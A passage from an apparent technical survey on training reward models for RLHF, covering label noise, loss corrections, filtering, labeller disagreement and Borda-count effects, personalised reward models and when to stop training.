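| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With 25% of labels replaced, the RM-Bench score matched the clean baseline, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points. The paper's main text claims that performance matches the baseline, without limiting this to RM-Bench.

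Reversing 11% of preferences lowered the score by 3.9 points in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, while swapping 10% lowered it by 0.9 in Wu's. The amount of data and training may explain much of the gap. Afsharrad and colleagues trained their models for five passes over 8,677 examples, which gives a network more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than one pass over 160,800 pairs. The losses and test sets also differ, and individual scores are erratic. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored 0.619 with half the labels replaced and 0.724 with three quarters.

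Afsharrad and colleagues found almost no harm from milder noise that shifted labels up or down by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench score was 0.846. But a shift of one level never reverses a preference, because "about equal" lies between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". RewardBench checks only the order of responses, so it is a poor test of whether errors in preference strength matter.

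### Real errors depend on the pair

A constant flip rate implies that a labeller is as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one, which is rarely true. This assumption fits rankings especially poorly. If each of the six labels from a ranking of four responses flipped independently with a probability of 0.2, 43% of prompts would have labels that contradict one another, which no ranking can produce. In a ranking, one misplaced response can reverse several labels at once.

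To allow for this, one can give each pair its own flip rate. The formula for the recorded probability still holds for each pair, but it preserves the order of the two answers only if that pair's flip rate is below one half. Some pairs can exceed one half even when the overall flip rate is low. For example, if labellers choose wrongly 60% of the time on 5% of pairs and 7.4% of the time on the rest, the overall flip rate is about 10%. The 5% might be pairs in which a confidently worded answer contains a subtle error. On those pairs, collecting more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the model's wrong ranking.

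Noise that depends on the pair can also be less harmful than constant noise. In Sun and colleagues' model of labeller skill, most errors fall on close pairs, and the labels fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every score multiplied by the skill β. With a constant flip rate, the labels no longer fit exactly, because labels on obvious pairs are flipped as often as those on close ones.

If a labeller tends to favour whichever response appears first, randomising the order makes the bias act like a constant rate of flipped labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result and also applies it to a labeller who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. But that bias does not average out, because the labeller is wrong on exactly the pairs where GPT-3.5 did better, whatever order the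 answers appear in. The reward model therefore learns to recognise GPT-4's style.

#### How noisy are real datasets?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report noise ratios for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
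| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures are the shares of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions, and not flip rates. Each sample is a single response with its own label, so HH-RLHF has exactly twice as many samples as training pairs. The chosen answer to a hard question may well be worse than the rejected answer to an easy one, so a classifier that judges each response on its own will contradict many labels even if every comparison was correct.

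The 47.8% figure for SHP would be implausible as a flip rate. If that many labels were flipped, 10,000 pairs would contain about as much information as 20 clean ones, yet a reward model trained on 10,000 SHP pairs in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment reached 78.4% accuracy on UltraFeedback. The low figures are also doubtful, because a classifier can learn a bias that labellers share, and the biased labels will then look consistent.

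### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is constant and known, a developer can change the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Let z be the reward difference in favour of the labelled winner and ℓ(z) the Bradley-Terry loss. The corrected loss is

ℓ_corrected(z) = [(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

In the carpet example, the reward difference is 1.2 and the losses for the two possible labels are 0.263 and 1.463. At e = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.137 and 1.863. If the careful choice agrees with the model, the recorded label agrees 80% of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.137) + 0.2 × 1.863 = 0.263, the same loss a clean label would have given.

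However, the corrected loss has no lower limit, unlike the ordinary one. At e = 0.2, once the model agrees with a label by a wide margin, each unit added to that margin lowers the loss by about a third of a unit, even if the label is wrong.

A safer correction builds the flips into the predicted probability:

loss = −log [e + (1 − 2e)σ(z)]

At e = 0.2, this loss can never exceed 1.61, so one badly wrong label has limited influence. When the model's scores contradict a label by a difference of 6, the slope is 0.007, compared with nearly 1 for the ordinary loss, so training in effect treats the label as a probable mistake.

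The reported gains are small. Nishimori and colleagues tested the first correction in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They flipped up to 40% of labels and gave the corrected method, rDPO, the true flip rate, e. On UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped, rDPO won 56.6% of comparisons with reference answers, against 57.0% for ordinary DPO. Their other results are similar. A likely reason is that the correction only multiplies the slope of the loss by 1/(1 − 2e) when the reward difference is near zero, much like a higher learning rate, and one epoch of training may not have moved the model far beyond that range.

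Pan and colleagues tested a correction of the second kind on single responses labelled good or bad, with 20% of the labels flipped. The mean squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.080 on HelpSteer and from 0.089 to 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Neither experiment shows what happens when the developer misjudges the flip rate, but the effect is easy to calculate if the data is unlimited. Suppose the true rate is 0.2.

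| Assumed flip rate | Estimate of a true difference of 0.41 | Estimate of a true difference of 2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | No finite value |

Assuming too low an error rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but assuming too high a rate is worse because it exaggerates the clearest preferences most. At an assumed rate of 0.3, no response should win more than 70% of recorded comparisons against another, so when one wins 74%, training keeps widening the difference between the two responses' rewards.

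Developers therefore have reason to choose a low estimate. They could obtain one by mixing 200 pairs with an obvious winner into the labellers' work. If the labellers get ten wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. This estimate is probably too low for harder pairs.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no estimate of the flip rate. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), is an example with K = 1. With flip rate e, the average loss on a pair is

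(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

Some loss functions give the two possible labels losses that add up to the same number, whatever the difference in reward between the responses. With such a function, flipping labels at a constant rate below one half multiplies the expected clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the reward model with the lowest expected loss on clean labels also has the lowest on noisy ones. This result doesn't hold for the Bradley-Terry loss, because the two losses add up to 1.7 at a reward difference of 1.2 and 6.0 at a difference of 6.

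The drawback of a symmetric loss is that it recovers only the order of responses. If 51% of labellers prefer A to B, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's score lead over B grows, just as it does if 99% prefer A. The size of a learned score difference is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people prefer a response. This matters in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N selection.

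Nishimori and colleagues first tried these losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually labelled the winner. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured accuracy on clean test pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Unhinged (1 − z) | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

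The sigmoid loss clearly did better, but the theory of symmetric losses doesn't fully explain why. With unlimited data and every pair compared, the Bradley-Terry loss would also rank the digits correctly at these flip rates. Its fall to 58.3% is probably due largely to fitting wrong labels for 100 epochs. The sigmoid loss is less prone to this because its slope is close to zero on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. For the same reason, it may be slow to correct a model that is confidently wrong. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it did by far the worst on clean labels.

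The advantage was smaller in the language-model experiments, which used 20,000 pairs and one epoch. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, the sigmoid loss won 63.3% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 60.3%. With 40% of labels flipped, the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. More than half of the 5.2-point lead at 40% was therefore already present without added flips. That initial 3-point lead could reflect noise already in the data, or simply a loss that suits the task.

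A symmetric loss does not need an estimate of the flip rate e, but it still depends on that rate being constant. If e varies between pairs but stays below one half, the factor 1 − 2e gives noisier pairs less weight, which may change the compromises the model makes. Where e is above one half, the factor is negative and the model learns the wrong order for those pairs. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover noise that depends on the pair.

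### Filtering and reweighting

Filtering removes suspect labels before or during training, and reweighting reduces their influence. Both depend on wrong labels looking different from right ones. A common test is whether a label contradicts the model's prediction. Iterative data smoothing, a related but milder method, gradually moves the labels towards those predictions.

Pan and colleagues also use similar responses as evidence. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on single responses with good or bad labels and repeats four steps during training:

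- A frozen language model turns each response into an embedding.
- The reward model predicts a label for each response.
- The program calculates the cost of matching each recorded label to each prediction. The cost is high if the two responses have distant embeddings or if the label and the prediction disagree.
- It finds the cheapest set of matches that uses only a fixed share of the data, then trains on those matches and ignores the rest.

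This matching is an example of optimal transport, a method for pairing two distributions with the smallest total mismatch. The share to keep is one minus the estimated noise ratio.

With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the gain came from leaving data out, since the error on HelpSteer rose only to 0.065 without the comparison of embeddings. Language models trained by reinforcement learning against these reward models were also somewhat safer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

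Pan and colleagues designed the method for noise that depends on the response, but they tested it with flip rates that depended only on whether the true label was good or bad. Such random errors stand out from the labels of similar responses. But if labellers consistently overlook the same kind of mistake, similar responses will share a wrong label and the filter will keep them all. Pan and colleagues note that noise resembling a genuine pattern may defeat the method.

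The error also depends on the estimated noise ratio. In their tests, the error was lowest when the method kept a share of labels close to the true share of clean ones, and it rose as the method kept nearly everything. If 10% of the 12,000 pairs in the invented dataset were wrong, a similar filter set to an estimate of 39% would discard 4,680 pairs, at least 3,480 of them correct. An estimate of 1.4% would leave more than 1,000 wrong labels in place. Either mistake is easy to make, because Cleanlab's estimates for real datasets range from 1.4% to 47.8% and don't measure wrong comparisons.

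Filtering out labels that contradict the model can distort a Bradley-Terry model's scores even when the quota is well chosen, because a label for the weaker response isn't necessarily a mistake. If 75% of careful labellers prefer A to B, the other 25% of labels are correct records of what people chose. If the filter removes half of that 25%, A wins 86% of the remaining comparisons, and the learned difference in score rises from 1.10 to 1.79. When the model is wrong about a kind of response, correct labels contradict it too, so the filter tends to discard the evidence that would correct the model.

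## Training on labellers who disagree

Labellers also disagree because their tastes differ. Collecting more labels can correct for random errors, but not for this.

### More labels do not settle a disagreement

Suppose 80% of the labels on a pair favour A. This could be because everyone prefers A but 20% of labels are flipped at random, or because 20% of people prefer B and nobody makes mistakes. In the first case, a majority vote works well. A single label is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time and a majority of nine 2.0%. In the second case, more labels give a better estimate of the 80% share, but the next labeller still has a 20% chance of preferring B, however many labels are collected.

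A developer has to ask the same people twice to tell random errors from differences in taste. Labels from different people agree 68% of the time in both cases. Labels from the same person also agree 68% of the time if the errors are random, but they always agree if tastes differ. The test can't distinguish a labeller who makes the same mistake twice from one with an unusual taste.

### What labellers disagree about

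Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if labellers chose different winners, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

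Three of the researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, which fall into four classes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
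| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which may explain why only MultiPref's labellers disagreed about safety.

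Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Errors are a mixed category, since one labeller may overlook a false claim that another notices and considers minor. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers inferred causes by reading the pairs rather than asking the labellers to judge them again. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, labellers may disagree because they prefer different lengths or because some of them read the longer answer hastily. The researchers' agreement about causes was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study makes it hard to treat all disagreement as noise, but it doesn't establish how much of it is noise.

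### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model that gives each response a single score can represent disagreement between labellers as a small difference between two responses' scores. For a 60/40 split, the right difference is 0.41. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn such differences. They trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every individual label, and tested the models on 500 held-out pairs.

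The reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when labellers disagreed as when they agreed. Training on individual labels lowered the models' confidence, but it did so on agreed pairs too. On MultiPref, the average probability given to the favoured response fell from 79% to 67% for agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% for pairs that most labellers had called a tie.

Another way to measure this is to draw at random one pair that labellers disagreed on and one that they agreed on, and count how often the model gives the first pair the smaller reward difference. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The Bradley-Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time, and two large public reward models were right 40% and 49% of the time.

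The definitions may explain part of this result. A divided pair must include at least one strong preference, whereas three slight preferences for A and one tie count as agreement. The responses in divided pairs may therefore differ more obviously, which tends to produce large reward differences. Even so, a developer can't assume that people disagree when the reward difference is small or agree when it is large.

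Language models that judge responses directly did little better. On MultiPref, one such model named a winner for 74% of the pairs that labellers disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on, though on HelpSteer2 it did so for 57% and 65%, respectively.

### What one score learns from a divided population

Suppose 60% of labellers favour A by 2 and 40% favour B by 4, and each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a random labeller picks A is

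0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

With enough labels, the reward model learns a difference of log(0.536/0.464) = 0.14 in favour of A. But the mean utility difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B.

The logistic curve causes this reversal. The 40% already choose B 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change their labels. If they favoured B by 400 instead of 4, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

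Less reliable labellers would bring the result closer to the mean reward. If every labeller's skill β fell from 1 to 0.5, A would win only 48.6% of comparisons and the model would score B higher. Lowering β shrinks the scaled reward differences into the range where the logistic curve is nearly straight, so the average probability follows the average reward more closely.

No training method can recover mean utility from these labels alone, because a population in which everyone favours A by 0.14 would also choose A 53.6% of the time, and its mean utility favours A. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who gave each label.

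#### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the reward model learns instead. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instruction the labeller followed. In HH-RLHF, for example, some labellers were judging helpfulness and others harmlessness.

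The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats another response:

Borda count of a = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses in order of Borda count, if the developer compares random pairs and the model can give each response any score. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, so

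sum over b of P(a preferred to b) = sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is proportional to the Borda count of a, and the right side rises with its score. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. (The proof adds a small penalty on large scores to make sure that a minimum exists.)

With two responses, this amounts to majority rule. With more, the order can depend on which other responses the developer sampled. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of people assign these rewards:

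| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If P and Q make up equal shares of the sampled responses and R makes up the rest, the model ranks Q above P when R's share is 2%, but P above Q when it is 4%. The labellers' opinions of P and Q are the same in both cases, and even unlimited labels would not remove the effect.

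Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of people strongly favour short summaries, giving them a reward 4 higher than long ones, a third strongly favour long summaries, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, even though their average reward is 1 and that of short and long summaries is 1.33.

However, the reversal in this example is tiny. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, which gives a reward difference of 0.013. Reducing the standard error to the size of that 0.3-point lead would take about 25,000 labels on one pair. Best-of-N selection with a perfectly fitted model would still choose medium summaries, but a difference this small would barely affect reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

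Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for the answers from the choices of Republicans, Democrats and others. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight between the answers changed the Borda winner. Real divisions of opinion can therefore be large enough to produce this effect, but the survey's answers are positions on a scale, not responses from a language model.

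#### Whether to call this an error

The argument for calling it an error is that it can harm minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are wealthy and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to penalise that information. This saves most users a little time but may deprive a few of the chance to go to college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that labellers could gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants short answers could vote against every long one, even when it is clearly better, to lower the Borda count of long answers.

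But mean utility doesn't measure how much a choice matters to each person. A reward difference of 4 means only that a person chooses B 98% of the time, and people may choose their own country's spelling almost every time while hardly caring about it. Since equally consistent choices can reflect a trivial taste or a vital interest, averaging the reward differences doesn't protect the students who need grants. Counting each labeller equally at least follows a familiar principle.

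Shirali and colleagues defend averaging on mathematical grounds. Each person's reward has an arbitrary zero point, and shifting it doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the options, but it can change the ranking under a rule such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group. The argument doesn't determine the weights, and treating everyone's units as equal assumes that they all choose with the same amount of noise.

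A majority-based order is therefore defensible for many purposes, but an order that changes because the developer sampled more of some third response is much harder to defend. In practice the two rules may agree. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a co-author's talk on the Borda result, notes that preference learning does recover the order of the underlying utilities in some cases.

### Training on pairs with more or less agreement

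Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether pairs that labellers agree on make the best training data. They used 64,832 human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. From the pairs with more than one label, they made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with the full range of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 random pairs.

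The set with a range of agreement gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and the ratings rank the summaries in the same order.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
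| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on the highest-agreement set was best at judging factual consistency, and the one trained on the set with a range of agreement was best at judging coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models learn superficial signs of quality from pairs with an obvious winner, and subtler signs from harder pairs. When they used the reward models to train a small summariser, its summaries overlapped most with the reference summaries if the reward model was trained on a range of agreement, and least if it was trained on low agreement.

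The advantage over random sampling is less certain, because few pairs had repeated labels and the random set had a similar spread of agreement. The study also provides little evidence about people with opposing tastes. An 11–11 vote could come from 22 people who each find the summaries equally good, or from two groups with firm, opposite views. In either case, a majority label for that pair is close to random, which may be why the low-agreement set did so badly. A model could still learn from such a pair if the label recorded the tie.

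### Predicting the preferences of new people

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of held-out labellers (69.6% accuracy, ± 0.9) only slightly less accurately than those of labellers in the training groups (72.4%). This suggests that the models would also work for new labellers of the same kind. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because OpenAI recruited all the labellers through two companies and selected them with a screening test. The test favoured people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The labellers also worked from the same detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

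Groups from such a pool probably resemble each other more than they resemble the public. An average over them can also hide low accuracy for a few people. If two of 40 labellers came from a community whose preferences the model predicted with 55% accuracy instead of 70%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.75 points, less than the margin quoted for the held-out groups.

OpenAI hired other labellers from the same companies without giving them the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did. The test compared the finished language model with a much weaker one, so it required less agreement between labellers than predicting a choice between two similar answers would. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and that broader groups need more study.

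A more recent test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), looks at individual users' preferences. It uses 2,830 questions on art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those wishes and one that avoided them. Reward models then compared the two without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest score in any subject, 75.9%, and the conventional reward models scored between 48.5% and 75.0%.

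These figures probably overstate how well general reward models predict personal preferences. Human annotators rated the preferred responses about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6, so a model could often pick the right response on general quality alone. A language model also wrote both responses around users' real wishes, which makes the choice clearer than most. To test generalisation directly, researchers could have people from different populations judge the same ordinary pairs, then train a reward model on one population's labels and measure its accuracy on each of the others.

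### Ways to train on disagreement

Developers can respond to disagreement in several ways, which differ in how many labels they need.

| Method | Labels per pair | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | At least three | One |
| Vote shares | At least two | One |
| Graded labels | One | One |
| Mean and variance of each reward | Three to five in the main test | One |
| Several reward models that match vote shares | 3.5 to 10 on average in tests | One |
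| Correction for differences between people | One | Two |
| A separate model for each person or group | One from each | Enough to fit the model |

#### Majority vote and vote shares

Training on majority votes exaggerates the reward difference between two responses when labellers disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. With one label per pair, the model learns a difference of 0.41. With five votes per pair, A wins the majority 68% of the time and the difference rises to 0.77. With 25 votes, the difference is 1.70, although people's opinions are the same.

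Training on vote shares avoids this. If a share p of labellers chose A, and d is A's score minus B's, the loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. It is the average of the ordinary losses for the individual labels, so keeping every label as a separate training example has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues trained models on individual labels, which in effect gave them the vote shares, but these models could not tell pairs that labellers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Training on vote shares keeps the information about disagreement, but a network still has to learn which features divide people.

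Four labels on a pair give only a rough estimate of a 60/40 split, with a standard error of 24 percentage points. The network can average over similar pairs, so it may not need an accurate estimate for each one. If the aim is only to train a single score, four labels on one pair will often help less than one label on a pair from each of four prompts. Repeated labels are more useful for measuring disagreement.

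#### Graded labels

A labeller can also say how much better one response is. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) put these grades into the loss for vote shares, counting "slightly better" as p = 0.75 and a tie as 0.5. Their theory requires each grade to match, on average, the share of the population that prefers the first response. They suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

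If labellers could do this, each label would be much more informative. For a pair with a true share of 60%, a binary label has a variance of 0.24. A label that is either 0.5 or 0.75 and averages 0.6 has a variance of 0.015, a sixteenth as much. Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades never worsen their measure of overfitting.

In their experiment, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the grades for training two smaller ones. On RewardBench, the accuracy of the Llama 3.2 1B model rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three grade levels and 81.0% with five. Accuracy on pairs similar to the training data hardly changed. The grades met the theory's requirement because the program drew them from the larger model's probabilities. Human labellers may not meet it, because they may not know what others prefer. If a labeller who likes bulleted lists reports "much better" and one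 who dislikes them reports "much worse", the labels are as variable as binary ones.

Graded labels of this kind don't recover mean utility either. In the example with A and B, labellers who reported their own choice probabilities would give grades of 0.88 and 0.02, which average 0.536 as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if labellers instead rate each response separately, fitting the ratings by least squares gives their mean, but treating that as mean utility assumes that everyone's "4 out of 5" means the same thing.

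#### Distributions over rewards

A reward model can output a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score, with a large variance where labellers disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this method and used it on HH-RLHF, where the two sets of instructions conflict. Penalising responses with high-variance rewards made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training).

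Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using ties and strengths of preference, and by accounting for each person's tendency to give similar responses similar ratings. On MultiPref, their version had the same pairwise accuracy as the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, about 66%, but was better at detecting disagreement. In 61.5% of comparisons, it gave a pair that divided labellers a higher disagreement score than a pair they agreed on, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley-Terry model. A method that predicts the full range of ratings reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Both 61.5% and 64.8% are better than chance, but many divided pairs would still go unnoticed.

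A variance shows that people disagree but not what each side wants. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that favour A equals the share of people who favour A. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate language model, and users can choose between these language models or see several answers.

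In principle, a small set of reward models can match the vote shares closely. If 25 models each copied the preferences of a different randomly chosen person, the average squared error in the vote shares would be at most 1/(4 × 25) = 0.01. But nobody can observe a person's preferences in full, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard. Their practical method trains up to eight models, the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error.

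On four datasets, using two to four models matched held-out vote shares better than using any single model that always picks the majority's choice, but such a model is a weak baseline. When labellers split 60/40 on a pair, it has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict 60% with no error. The stronger argument for using several models is that they rank responses differently, as these did in a test with 100 responses to each of 50 prompts.

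The models may not correspond to real groups. Suppose half of people prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones. Vote shares can't show whether these are the same people, so infinitely many populations fit the data. The number of labels per pair also limits how well one can check the result. With four labels on a pair where people split 60/40, even a correct prediction of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.06 against the recorded share.

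#### Using labeller identities

Two labels from the same person reveal more about differences in taste than two anonymous labels do. In the example where 60% favour A by 2 and 40% favour B by 4, a person who judges the pair twice picks A both times with probability 47%. If everyone had the same tastes, the figure would be 0.536² = 29%, so the excess measures how much people differ.

Shirali and colleagues use this variation to correct the predicted probability. If m is the mean reward difference and V its variance between people,

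P(A preferred) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. In the example m is −0.4 and V is 8.64. Ignoring the variance gives 40.1% and the correction gives 60.6%, against a true value of 53.6%. The correction halves the error but overshoots, because it is an approximation for small differences. They developed it for DPO, but the same formula applies to reward differences.

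Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that learning from labellers who differ in unobserved ways requires preferences over three responses rather than two. The rankings in the invented dataset would meet that requirement, as long as the developer keeps each ranking whole instead of splitting it into anonymous pairs.

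With enough labels, a developer can train a reward model for each person or group, then average the results or keep them separate. But each labeller in the invented dataset supplied only 600 pairs. By the earlier estimate of 50 pairs per feature, that is enough for only 12 features, even if the pairs are independent. Personal models therefore have to share most of what they learn. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* does this by inferring hidden variables for each user, which a shared reward model takes as input.

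Early comparisons show no clear benefit from personalisation. In Ma and colleagues' test, the variational method scored 58% to 67%, depending on the subject, compared with 58% to 61% for a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B. InternLM2-7B, a general reward model given no information about individual users, scored 66% to 75%. However, the test suited personalised methods poorly because it had only one question per user, and these methods normally learn from several.

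## Deciding when to stop training

The label on a pair may record a careless click or an unusual taste. A large network that sees the pair often enough can memorise the label, which doesn't help it judge new pairs. Developers therefore usually stop long before the training loss reaches its minimum, and many stop after a single epoch.

### The one-epoch rule

The best-known evidence for stopping after one epoch comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that training their reward model for more epochs quickly made it overfit and obviously raised validation loss, though they don't say by how much. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

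Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. Cohere attributes the collapse to memorisation but gives no figures for it. It instead trained its reward model in two stages, with different data in each. The first stage was one epoch over about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabelled by several existing reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples and a peak learning rate less than a tenth of that in the first.

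Other teams have trained for longer without a collapse. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 pairs. They ran some models for five epochs to study how predictions changed, and accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly. They trained the models they put to use until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually for one or two epochs.

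RewardBench 2 (2025) introduces a harder successor to the RewardBench test set and describes reward models trained for the paper. A second epoch of training reportedly raised one model's benchmark score from 64.8 to 68.7, while the score of the language model trained against it stayed at about 60.

### Why the results differ

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters and Singhal and colleagues' had 7 billion. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also reported overfitting after one or two epochs in smaller models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters.

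The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because the model that had far more updates held up better. InstructGPT's single epoch covered 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, or about 520 updates. Singhal and colleagues used a similar learning rate but batches of about four pairs, so one epoch on their largest dataset took about 25,000 updates.

A more likely reason is that Singhal and colleagues' models had memorised little. The team tracked the reward difference on each training pair from the second epoch to the fifth, and for most pairs it stayed close to zero. A model that had memorised its training pairs would score the preferred response well above the other in nearly all of them. The team appears to have used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and this may have made memorising harder.

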